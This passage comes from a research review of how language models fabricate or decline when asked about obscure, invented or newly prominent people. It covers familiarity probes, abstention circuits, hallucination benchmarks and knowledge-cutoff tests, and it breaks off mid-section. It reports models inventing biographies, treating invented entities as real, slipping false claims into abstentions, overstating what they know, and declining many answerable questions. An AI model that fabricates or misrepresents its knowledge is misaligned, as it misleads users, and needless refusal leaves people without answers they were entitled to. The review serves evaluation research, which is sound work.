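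Exposure seems to account for much of the difference. Further training on Polish text, which turned one version of Llama into a PLLuM model, raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36. In a similar comparison with a Mistral model, the correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.28. Page views only approximate exposure, though, and would overstate it for newly prominent people.

The signal also carried over between languages. When Brzezinka replaced the Polish question with an English one and left the name unchanged, probes kept 96 to 101 per cent of their AUROC. For names they hadn't been trained on, they kept 98 to 100 per cent in Bielik but only 74 to 93 per cent in Gemma-4. The test doesn't show what happens when the name changes too, as from "Leo XIV" to the Polish "Leon XIV".

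The steering experiment used Gemma-4-12B because it was the only model that regularly declined to answer questions. The table shows how often it declined questions about athletes, with 42 names in each group.

| Athletes | Normally | Steered towards "familiar" | Steered towards "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | No figure given |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | No figure given |

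Steering towards "unfamiliar" also raised the rate of declining to its maximum for the obscure and invented athletes, though Brzezinka gives an exact rate only for the well-known ones. Steering towards "familiar" made the model fluently invent biographies for people it would otherwise have declined to discuss. Steering with random patterns of the same size produced incoherent text. As in the earlier experiments, these results show that the signal can affect whether the model declines, but not that the model's decisions normally depend on it.

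Whether a model declines to answer seems to depend on more than the familiarity signal. When asked about well-known athletes, Gemma-4-12B tended to decline for those with the weakest signal. For obscure and invented athletes, the signal's strength barely predicted when it would decline, but activity in later layers predicted this well. On the larger dataset, it declined 52 to 64 per cent of the time for real people in the three occupations but only 3 per cent of the time for real cities. Brzezinka interprets this difference as a special caution about biographies. Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 carried the same kind of signal but never declined in 1,600 answers each. A familiarity signal evidently doesn't prevent fabrication unless training has also taught the model to act on it.

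### Answering by default

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a sequence almost opposite to Anthropic's. In the ten open models they tested, the early layers push towards answering, and the push towards abstaining comes late and is often too weak.

They measured the balance just before the model writes its first word:

margin = score of the likeliest word that begins an answer − score of the likeliest word that begins an admission of ignorance

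A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer. The margin's sign matched what the model then did 97.6 per cent of the time. The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but on average it was still positive for 27 per cent of the unanswerable ones.

The margin is a sum of contributions from the model's components, so the researchers could look for the components that mattered. They placed an adjustable gate on each one and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open or close every gate and noted which ones resisted, typically about 5 per cent. Even when a model eventually abstained, the contributions favoured answering until about 80 per cent of the way through its layers.

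One case involved the open research question of whether simple tools and data sharing could improve how multiple sclerosis is monitored. In Llama 3.2 3B, a single component added 8.3 to the margin. Many others lowered it, but it ended at 7.9 and the model answered yes.

Strengthening the components that favour abstention cut the share of unanswerable questions that the model answered from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but raised the share of answerable questions that it declined from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. A small classifier that read the components individually raised the share of correct decisions from 69 to 81 per cent and cut the share of answerable questions declined to 12.7 per cent.

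Nguyen and colleagues didn't test Claude, and they asked about unsolved problems, false premises and missing documents rather than unfamiliar names, so their results don't refute Anthropic's account of Batkin and Karpathy. But their results make it doubtful that all models decline by default, and so does the fact that the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models almost never declined. The default probably varies with how developers train their assistants.

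If a model declines by default, slight familiarity with a newly prominent person's name could be harmful because it stops the model from declining as it would for a complete stranger. Familiarity makes less difference in a model that answers by default, since that model is already less likely to decline questions about strangers.

### Why a little familiarity could be worse than none

The worry about partial familiarity can be put in terms of two quantities. Let *a* be the chance that the model answers a question about someone, and *c* the chance that its answer is right. The chance of a false answer is then

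a × (1 − c)

Both quantities should rise as a person appears more often in the training data, but one may rise before the other. The figures below are made up to show what happens if *a* rises first.

| Person | Chance of answering (a) | Chance the answer is right (c) | Chance of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Mentioned in a few articles | 80% | 25% | 60% |
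| Famous for years | 98% | 95% | 5% |

The model is most likely to give a false answer about the barely known person. But if seeing a few articles about that person left its chance of answering at 30 per cent, its chance of answering falsely would be about 23 per cent, lower than for a stranger. The hypothesis therefore depends on recognition making the model noticeably more willing to answer, not just on a gap between recognition and knowledge.

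Anthropic's Karpathy example is the clearest natural case in which this seems to have happened. However, Karpathy is a well-known researcher about whom the model lacked one kind of fact, so he isn't much like a regional judge who appears in five articles. Batson may be a closer comparison, and the model declined to answer the question about him. The steering experiments also support part of the hypothesis, since increasing familiarity without adding any facts produced invented biographies. They don't show how many mentions a name needs before this happens naturally.

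The Bielik results support the other part, that recognition of a name comes before reliable facts about the person. But those models declined to answer only twice in 2,520 responses about athletes, so there was almost no declining for familiarity to suppress.

The most direct evidence, from Gemma-4-12B, is mixed. The model declined to answer questions about obscure real athletes more often than about invented ones (81 per cent against 64 per cent), the reverse of what the hypothesis predicts. The groups were small and their margins of error overlap, so the test failed to find the predicted effect but did not prove the opposite. The obscure athletes may also have been so rare in the training data that their names registered as unfamiliar.

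The larger dataset shows the opposite pattern. In it, Gemma-4-12B declined 44 per cent of the time for real names and 62 per cent for invented ones. When it answered about real people and places, its answers were mostly wrong for about nine in ten of them. By a rough calculation, it gave false answers about half the time for real names, compared with at most 38 per cent for invented ones. This is what the hypothesis predicts, but the real names range from obscure to famous and include cities, so the comparison doesn't isolate people with only a few mentions.

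Other experiments leave the question open. Ferrando and colleagues discarded names that were neither clearly known nor clearly unknown, which are the most relevant cases here. These would have included a basketball player about whom the model got only one fact right. Nguyen and colleagues didn't vary familiarity with a person. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), two current commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, claimed to know a specific person for 14 to 20 per cent of invented names, so false familiarity evidently doesn't require even a few mentions of a person.

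### Names from after the cutoff

None of these experiments grouped people by when they became prominent. Brzezinka suggests testing entities from after the cutoff as a follow-up. The closest existing check is in an appendix by Ferrando and colleagues. They treated August 2024 as the models' knowledge cutoff and recorded how often the titles of 283 songs released after it activated each feature.

| Share of new song titles that activated | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
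|---|---|---|---|
| the "known" feature | 13% | 22% | 6% |
| the "unknown" feature | 76% | 55% | 53% |

New song titles activated the "unknown" feature much more often than the "known" one, as the researchers expected. But in the Gemma models, the "unknown" feature did not activate for almost half of them. Some titles may have appeared in the training data, since songwriters often reuse phrases. People share names too, so a suspect with the same name as a retired footballer could register as familiar from the first day of news coverage. The check measured only internal activity, so it doesn't show whether the models would have invented facts about the songs.

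"Leo XIV" is even harder to predict. The name was new in May 2025, but it resembles the names of thirteen earlier popes, so a model might respond to it as a familiar kind of name. A question such as "Who is the pope?" contains no unfamiliar name to detect, so the familiarity signal is unlikely to stop the model from giving the outdated answer.

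## Tests with invented and rarely mentioned names

Researchers can also study fabrication by asking a model questions and checking its answers. If they ask about something invented, any specific claim about it is false, so nobody has to look anything up. Questions about real subjects that few people have written about are closer to what users ask, but someone has to find the true answers, and a claim that no source supports may still be true.

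### Lower accuracy on rarer subjects

*FActScore* (2023), by Min, Krishna and colleagues, describes a widely used method for testing models on real people. They asked models for biographies of people with Wikipedia articles. Software split each biography into short claims and checked them against the article, and the score was the share of claims the article supported. OpenAI was still using its biography prompts around the release of GPT-5. With browsing disabled, OpenAI measured average hallucination rates from 3.7 to 37.7 per cent across seven of its models.

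Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *WildHallucinations*, extended the method to subjects that people had asked chatbots about. They collected about 7,900 names of people, places, products and other things, about half of them without a Wikipedia page. They asked 15 models for a paragraph on each and checked the claims against web pages. Models without search produced far fewer fully correct paragraphs about rarer names. In a further comparison, all eight models did worse on names without a Wikipedia page. People were a hard category. Only two of the 15 models had more than 90 per cent of their claims about people supported, compared with seven for places.

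The lower scores for rarer names don't come only from fabrication, because Zhao and colleagues gave no credit when a paragraph contained an error or when the model declined to write one. Their measure of rarity also fits newly prominent people badly. They estimated rarity from the probability Llama-3-8B assigned to the name, so a new minister with an ordinary-sounding name could be classed as well known.

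Their other measure, the share of claims that web pages supported, left out questions that models declined to answer. Claude 3 Haiku came first with 93.4 per cent, but it answered only 73 per cent of the time, less often than any other model. On the names that all five leading models answered, GPT-4o led by 95.1 to 93.7 per cent.

### PhantomBench

*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is the largest test with invented subjects. Jung and Gonen generated 62,411 concepts by recombining parts of real ones. About 37,000 are technical terms, such as "entermolecule chemistry". The rest, which they call entities, are mostly events, such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" and the "Delta Air train crash".

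To check that the concepts didn't exist, the researchers searched for each exact phrase, with several capitalisations, in a public collection of 3.4 billion documents. This removed 28 per cent of the original candidates. The collection ends in 2023 and is incomplete, so they also ran a Google-assisted check on 2,260 of the surviving concepts. It flagged 4.6 per cent as real, and leaving those out barely changed the results.

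They then tested 23 models, using the full set for the six most widely used open models and smaller subsets for the others. Some questions asked directly whether a concept existed. Others were *presupposing questions*, which assume something is true. "Where was the event held?", for example, assumes that there was an event. Another model graded each reply as an abstention or a hallucination. The table shows the percentage of replies that treated an invented entity as real, across 1,200 such entities.

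| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When was it? | Where was it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9 | 31 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 | 19 | 11 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 38 | 26 | 34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, was three times as likely to accept an invented entity when asked where it was as when asked whether it existed. The gap was wider for invented technical terms. The model accepted 6 per cent of them as real but gave a meaning for 42 per cent. It also did worse than the slightly older Gemini 3.5 Flash on every question about entities, so newer models aren't always safer. Larger models aren't always safer either. Qwen 3 with 14 billion parameters gave a location for 16 per cent of the invented entities, and the 32-billion version did so for 43 per cent.

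Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to fabricate when a question presupposes that its subject exists. The table supports this for most models, though Llama 3.1 8B accepted invented entities least often when the question presupposed a date or place. Presupposition can't be the whole explanation, because "What is it?" presupposes less than "When was it?", yet Gemini 3.6 Flash failed twice as often on "What is it?". The researchers suggest that open-ended questions allow more plausible answers. The names may also help a model make up an answer, since it can infer that a short film festival in Melbourne shows short films. A personal name reveals much less, perhaps a likely nationality and gender. For people, the figures for "when" and "where" may therefore be the better guide.

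### Reasoning models

Jung and Gonen also found more fabrication in models trained to reason at length before answering than in most others. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B, set to low reasoning effort, classed only 5 per cent of the invented entities as real but gave a location for 80 per cent. For DeepSeek-R1 32B, the figures were 15 and 64 per cent.

With more reasoning, at medium effort, GPT-OSS gave a location for 68 per cent of the names instead of 80. But it finished only about half of these replies before reaching the length limit, and the researchers calculated the rate from the finished ones. If the model more often failed to finish when it was least sure of the name, the true difference could be larger or smaller.

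Gemma 3 12B, which isn't a reasoning model, did worse than both, and no two models in the study differ only in whether they reason. The result is therefore weak evidence that reasoning itself causes fabrication, but it is a reason to test reasoning settings separately.

### Do invented names stand in for rare ones?

*PhantomBench* would be more useful here if models responded to real but rare names as they do to invented ones. To test this, Jung and Gonen asked eight models the same questions about real concepts that appeared at most 15 times in the document collection and about common ones that appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of concept, abstention rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.777 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.306 with those for common ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

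When the models abstained on invented or rare concepts, they mostly admitted uncertainty, suggested that the user meant something else or asked for context, in similar proportions for both. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed and declined only to supply the detail.

This correlation is the best evidence that results from invented subjects are informative about real ones. A model that rarely abstains on invented subjects probably rarely abstains on obscure real ones too. But the correlation is across models and question types, so it can't be used to predict what a model will do with a particular name. It also covers only whether the models abstained. The researchers didn't check how many of the answers about rare concepts were true, and some would have been, because those concepts are real.

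### Abstentions that contain false claims

A model can decline to answer a question and still mislead the user. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely and found that in 23, the model made specific claims about something related. Eleven of those 23 included a falsehood. For example, when asked about the "Delta Air train crash", Mistral 7B replied that this wasn't a widely known incident, then described a 2017 shuttle train collision at Los Angeles airport that never happened. Such replies counted as successes in the test, so its hallucination rates understate the overall rate of false statements.

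Researchers also disagree about how to grade cautious guesses. *PhantomBench* counts a reply as an abstention if it breaks a name into parts and makes a cautious guess. The grading instructions in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) classify "I am not sure, but his name might be John" as a hallucination, even if his name is John. A model that replied "She may have studied law in Lyon" about a new minister would pass the first test and fail the second. Users may well remember such a guess without its warning, so the stricter rule seems safer for claims about people, although it penalises honest hedging.

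### The missing people

*PhantomBench* contains no invented people. One of its sources of real names included people, but Jung and Gonen removed them for privacy reasons. The method would also work poorly for people's names. A phrase such as "entermolecule chemistry" that appears in none of 3.4 billion documents almost certainly means nothing, but a plausible first name and surname missing from the same documents may still belong to several people who have never been in the news.

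In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models from 2024 on invented animals, plants, bacteria, medicines, businesses, events and products, but again not people. The results depended heavily on the kind of name. GPT-4o accepted 66 per cent of the invented species and medicines, whose names mixed parts of real ones, but only 19 per cent of the businesses, events and products, whose names came from other language models. Because these rates differ so much, neither is a safe estimate for invented people, let alone real ones.

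The most direct results for invented people are in the previous section, where Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to know 14 to 20 per cent of them. The software researcher Martin Monperrus ran a small test about real people outside the public eye.

### One researcher's biography

In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) gave models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the replies himself, so he could recognise errors that no outside grader would catch, such as a photography hobby he doesn't have. He gives the number of models as 29, but his full results list 33. Thirteen of the 33 made no false claims, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

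Other models made many false claims about him. Grok 4 made nine, including that he had received a major European research grant, and GPT-OSS 20B made at least ten. Several models gave him a doctorate from the wrong university or in the wrong year, or credited him with other people's software. Most of these errors would look reasonable in a software engineering professor's biography, so a stranger would have trouble spotting them. Newer models weren't consistently better. GPT-5.1 made two false claims and Gemini 3 Pro made four, while the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made none.

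These counts of errors per biography are not adjusted for length, so a model could score zero by saying very little. GPT-5 nano wrote the shortest reply and made no errors, while GPT-OSS 20B made the most errors in the longest reply, which was eight times as long. Qwen3-235B, which isn't in the ranking, replied that there was no widely recognised figure of that name. Monperrus accepts this as true but calls it a different kind of failure, because the reply contained no biography.

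The test shows that a model can write about a little-known person without inventing anything. But it covers only one person, with one reply per model. He is also in some ways an easier case than a newly prominent person. He has published research for years, so models may have seen his name many times. His career didn't change suddenly just after their training ended, and he knows of nobody else with his name.

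### The cost of declining

A model can avoid fabrication by declining to answer whenever it is uncertain, but it will then also decline some questions it could have answered correctly. Bang and colleagues measured both effects. Llama 3.1 405B accepted 7 per cent of invented names, the lowest rate among the 13 models they tested, while GPT-4o accepted 42 per cent. They also asked 5,000 short questions with answers in Wikipedia. Llama declined 57 per cent and GPT-4o declined 4 per cent. As a result, Llama gave fewer wrong answers than GPT-4o (about 12 per cent of all questions, against 43) but also fewer right ones (32 per cent, against 53).

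*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in later models. The researchers picked random people, companies, paintings and other subjects from Wikidata and asked 25 models for a short overview of each, including three particular facts. Software compared each overview with a description of the subject and marked it as off target if they differed too much. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's published rates.

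| Model | Declined | Off target, as share of answers | Off target, as share of all questions | On target, as share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 10.1% | 8.2% | 7.4% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.9% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.4% | 13.0% | 6.6% | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7% | 7.7% | 3.9% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher rate of off-target answers than GPT-5 among the questions each model answered, but a slightly lower rate among all questions. The first rate measures the risk that an answer is off target, and the second measures the risk that a question leads to such an answer. However, Claude Sonnet 4 gave an on-target overview only about half as often as GPT-5.

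An on-target overview could still get facts wrong. Robertson and colleagues checked the three requested facts separately, but they counted a missing fact as an error, so that score combines invented facts with missing ones. The software's classification of overviews as on target matched human judgement only 79 per cent of the time.

### What OpenAI measures

OpenAI built a test called PersonQA from questions and publicly available facts about people. OpenAI's system card for the o1 models, a report on safety testing, gives each model's accuracy on the test and how often it hallucinated. The card first describes accuracy as covering attempted answers, and then as whether the model answered correctly, so it is unclear whether declining a question lowers the score. The card also doesn't say what the hallucination rate is a fraction of.

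The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) instead uses ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI counts how many of the new model's replies contain any error and how many repeat the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both counts. OpenAI chose difficult conversations, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary users get false answers.

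This test probably misses many errors about newly prominent people. Users can only flag errors they notice, and errors are hard to notice when the person is new to them. The flagged conversations were also with earlier models, and a person who was new to those models may have months of coverage in GPT-6 Astra's training data.

### What the newest models do when they lack an answer

The testing company Artificial Analysis has more recent figures, though not specifically about people. Its test, introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and business. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer does not lower it.

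Models have improved quickly on this test. When it appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The newer version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger.

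The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which has an unusual denominator:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + declined questions)

The rate estimates how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. The lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed in April 2026 was 17 per cent. By November, Gemini 4 Argon had reached 4 per cent on the harder version of the test.

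A model can have both a high net score and a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly, more than any other model. Its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22 per cent wrong and gave partial answers or declined to answer on about 10 per cent. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, is therefore about 22 ÷ 32, or 69 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon has a published hallucination rate of 11 per cent. Combined with its net score of 54, this implies that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong.

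For newly prominent people, the hallucination rate is the more relevant of the two measures because it reflects whether a model declines when it doesn't know the answer. Fable 5.1's net score comes largely from how much it knows, which helps little with a minister appointed after its training ended. These results suggest that Gemini 4 Carbon would fabricate less about her than Fable 5.1 would without search. However, the questions cover professional knowledge, and a model may be more cautious about people. In Brzezinka's tests, Gemma-4-12B declined far more often for real people than for cities.

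### Comparing the rates

All of these tests have something that people call a hallucination rate or an accuracy score, but the figures answer different questions.

| Test | What the figure counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| *PhantomBench* | Replies that treat an invented concept as real | All questions, or all finished replies for reasoning models |
| *HalluLens*, invented names | Replies that treat an invented name as real | All questions |
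| *HalluLens*, Wikipedia questions | Wrong or unverifiable answers | Questions the model attempted |
| *WildHallucinations* | Claims that web pages support | All claims in replies that didn't decline |
| *KGHaluBench* | Overviews that don't match the subject | Questions the model attempted |
| *AA-Omniscience* | Wrong answers | Questions without a fully right answer |
| *MonperrusBench* | False claims | No denominator, only a count per biography |

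Suppose a model gets 80 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 10. It answered 10 per cent of all questions wrongly, 11 per cent of those it attempted and 50 per cent of those it didn't get right. A reader who compared the 50 per cent with a *PhantomBench* rate would conclude that the model was far worse than it is. Even figures with the same denominator aren't fully comparable, because some tests count every false claim and others give each reply a single mark.

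### From invented names to people in the news

Presupposing questions should have a similar effect when they are about newly prominent people, and the effect may be stronger. Someone who has read about a new justice minister already knows she exists, so they are likely to ask "What did she say about bail?" rather than "Is there a justice minister of that name?" A model with no record of her can't distinguish this true presupposition from a false one, so whatever leads it to accept the question about an invented festival should also apply here. The size of the effect is unclear because it varied so much between models.

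Models that include false details when they abstain on invented names should do the same with real people. A reply that admits to not knowing the minister could still name the wrong predecessor or describe an unrelated scandal. Invented and rare concepts are similar, so a model that often fabricates about invented subjects will likely fabricate about a person with only a handful of mentions. A test with invented names is an easy way to identify the worst models, but its rates shouldn't serve as forecasts for real people.

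Grading is the part of these tests that applies least well to newly prominent people. *PhantomBench* counts both "I have no information about that" and "That doesn't exist" as abstentions, but the second would be an outdated denial if a model said it about a newly prominent person. To use such a test for people in the news, researchers would have to separate denials from admissions of ignorance and count the denials as errors.

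Users asking about a real person may also supply true details, such as a new minister's party, the date of her appointment or a televised speech. These details could help a model recognise that the events are more recent than its training data, but they could also give it more material for a convincing guess. Tests with invented names can't show which effect is stronger, because the tester has to make up any such details too.

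Almost none of this research tests whether models confuse people who share a name, because the studies are designed to avoid such confusion. Zhao and colleagues discarded names with several meanings, Robertson and colleagues added birth years to help models identify the right person, and Monperrus counts his unique name as an advantage. These choices make grading easier, but people who suddenly become famous often share a name with someone already known.

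Tests of rare subjects also can't show how often a model gives outdated information about someone who has just changed jobs, because facts about something like an obscure painting seldom change.

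## Tests of whether models know where their knowledge ends

Researchers test how a model handles facts that became true late in its training or afterwards by asking about events with known dates and looking for when its answers get worse. Some also ask the model whether it knows each answer. A model that could tell where its knowledge stops could warn users that a new justice minister may have taken office too recently for it to know about her.

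### Three dates that people confuse

The developer provides a model's stated cutoff, and researchers measure its effective cutoff. The *claimed cutoff* is the date that the model's answers give or imply as the end of its knowledge. Researchers find it by asking the model directly, or by asking about many dated facts and noting the date after which it stops answering that it knows them.

Pęzik and colleagues compared all three dates for the models in *LLMLagBench*. The last column of the table below shows when each model's scores on news questions dropped.

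| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
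| GPT-OSS 120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The dates agree for GPT-4o but span almost three years for GPT-OSS 120B. September 2021 is the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, so GPT-OSS may be repeating a date from training text about earlier chatbots. A model has no record of when its developer collected the data, so it can only infer the date or repeat one it has learned.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish knowledge cutoffs to tell users when answers become unreliable, and don't guarantee that the model knows nothing later. The date may cover only the main training text, not user feedback collected afterwards. Some developers give no date, and Anthropic gives both a "reliable" cutoff and a training cutoff, which can be months apart. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026)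 lists August 2025 and January 2026, so someone who became famous in the autumn of 2025 would fall between the two cutoffs.

A developer can also supply later facts in the *system prompt*, the instructions that come before the user's first message. Anthropic reportedly used the Claude app's system prompt to tell a model with a November 2024 cutoff that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025. This can correct the model's answers about one very prominent person, but it makes the model look better informed about recent events than it is.

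The cutoff stated in a model's system prompt may affect which facts it gives. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they stated in the system prompt that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They caution that this could have been a guess, because by October the press was already discussing a visit. If it was not a guess, the model had stored the fact but did not give it until the prompt stated the November cutoff.

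### Finding the effective cutoff from news questions

*LLMLagBench* contains 1,713 questions, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. Pęzik and colleagues grouped about 80,000 news items into stories, had a language model draft about 8,400 questions, and kept those that nobody could reliably have answered before the news broke. One question is who was fatally shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. The answer is Brian Thompson, an insurance executive most people first heard of that day.

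The prompt told each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if necessary. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 2 against a reference answer. Its scores agreed well with those of two human graders on 500 questions, with kappas of 0.81 and 0.83. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

An algorithm then put the scores in date order and divided the timeline into stretches, choosing the divisions that minimise

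misfit within the stretches + penalty × number of divisions

The misfit is small when the scores in each stretch stay close to that stretch's average. The penalty stops the algorithm from adding a division for every week when scores are high or low by chance. The method doesn't fix the number of divisions in advance, so it can find several drops in one model's scores.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score dropped twice, from 1.25 on questions about events before February 2023 to 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and to 0.05 for later events. The share of questions it declined rose from 29 to 47 to 95 per cent over the same periods. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that a model with two such drops may have been trained mainly on text up to early 2023, then on a smaller amount of newer text. If so, the model could have only patchy knowledge of a person who became famous in 2024, well before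 its stated cutoff.

However, eleven models from nine developers had the first of their two drops between 19 and 26 February 2023. It seems unlikely that so many companies ended a stage of training in the same week. The models may share a source of web text that has less text from then on, or the questions may become harder from that point. The later drops vary much more between models and are probably better evidence about each model's training.

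Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 per cent of the questions after its last drop, Grok 4 declined 77 per cent, GPT-OSS 120B 32 per cent and the small Gemma 3 4B 13 per cent. The last two kept answering, mostly wrongly, despite an instruction not to speculate. Ordinary users rarely give that instruction, so they would probably see more guesses.

Scores can also understate what a model learned if its developer trained it to decline questions about anything after a certain date. Pęzik and colleagues therefore report how often each model declined to answer, along with its scores. They also warn that the grading model can accept an outdated denial. Asked when the boxer George Foreman died, a model might reply that he is still alive as of 2025. He died in March of that year, but the reply sounds reasonable and could get a high score.

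### Claiming to know too little or too much

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests, fact by fact, whether models' claims match their knowledge. Its benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, covering monthly economic statistics, share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that "predicts" past prices has already seen them.

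For each fact, the model first chose the value from four options. One question, for example, asked for the inflation rate in June 2023 and offered 3.0, 3.4, 3.2 and 2.8 per cent. A separate question listed each value twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a best guess with "I do not know this value". The model had to choose one of these eight options, so it gave an answer even when it denied knowing.

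A model can often answer such questions correctly by repeating last month's figure. To measure knowledge, the researchers excluded the numerical facts that can be guessed this way, leaving 1,340 facts. They also weighted interest-rate rises, cuts and unchanged rates equally, because the rate usually stays the same. With these controls, guessing scores about 27 per cent.

| Model | Right | Claims to know | Right when it claims to know | Right when it denies knowing |
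|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

Every model was more accurate on the facts it claimed to know, so the claims carry some information. But GPT-5 denied knowing many facts that it could pick out. Among the facts it denied knowing, it was right on 75 per cent of those from before its effective cutoff and 33 per cent of those from after it. Qwen3-8B claimed to know most of the facts but did little better than chance.

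GPT-5 doesn't necessarily understate its knowledge when it denies knowing a share price. Picking the price from four options takes less knowledge than producing it, just as the models in Davidson and colleagues' experiments could verify facts before they could produce them. A model with only weak knowledge of the right price might reasonably deny knowing it.

Qian and colleagues also compared when each model's knowledge ended with when its claims to know ended. They took knowledge to end when accuracy fell below the midpoint between chance and the model's 2015–2020 level, and claims to end when the model claimed to know less than half as often as in 2015–2020. GPT-5's knowledge and claims both ended in the third quarter of 2024, matching its stated cutoff. Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge ended in the second quarter of 2021, but its claims ended in the first quarter of 2023, seven quarters later.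 The method is somewhat sensitive to the thresholds. A looser threshold widened GPT-4o's gap from one quarter to six, while Llama's stayed at six or seven.

Llama's result also shows that a model's effective cutoff depends on what the questions are about. Pęzik and colleagues found Llama's last drop on news questions in September 2023, more than two years after its cutoff for economic facts. Its cutoff for people may differ from both.

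Some researchers still rely on a model's own account of what it knows. To find events that its model knew nothing about, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) selected eight that the model judged to be after its cutoff, including the 2024 Paris Olympics. FinDendro's results suggest that this method can include events the model does know about. The risk may be lower for large public events than for share prices, because models' claims about what they knew were much closer to their actual accuracy for Federal Reserve decisions.

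### From share prices to people

Economic series make good test material because a new value appears every month in the same form, so a drop in accuracy is unlikely to come from the questions. But this regularity also makes the series a poor stand-in for people.

FinDendro can't measure outdated denial because its questions give a model no reason to deny anything. A model trained to mid-2024 may not have the inflation figure for June 2026, but nothing in its training data contradicts the premise that there will be one. A question about Pope Leo XIV, by contrast, presupposes an election that the model may have no record of and that conflicts with what it learned about who is pope. FinDendro also can't measure namesake confusion.

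Models' errors in confidence may also differ for people. GPT-5's largest gap was for share prices, where it was right 59 per cent of the time but claimed to know the answer only 5 per cent of the time. Exact prices are hard to remember, which makes it easy to deny knowing them. "Who is the justice minister?" is more like a question about a Federal Reserve decision, for which models claimed to know about as much as they did or somewhat more. FinDendro therefore does not show that models will underestimate what they know about newly prominent people.

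### Four kinds of missing knowledge

EHQ-3000 includes events after the cutoff alongside invented subjects, so researchers can compare the two. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ)*, describe its 3,000 English questions, divided equally among four types:

- Questions about invented people, organisations, places, scientific concepts and works.
- Questions about real events after the model's cutoff, in politics, science and technology, sport, world affairs and economics.
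- Questions about real but obscure facts.
- Questions about a supplied document from which the researchers have removed the answer.

The researchers tested 14 models in August 2026 with search and reasoning off. They excluded models whose reasoning they couldn't disable, so the results don't cover many of the strongest current systems.

Software gave each reply one of four labels: abstention, hedged answer, confident right answer or confident wrong answer. A second prompt asked the model how confident it was. Three scores follow from the labels and the stated confidence:

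EHQ1 = share of replies that abstain or hedge

EHQ2 = 1 − share of replies that are confident and wrong

EHQ3 = 1 − average gap between stated confidence and accuracy

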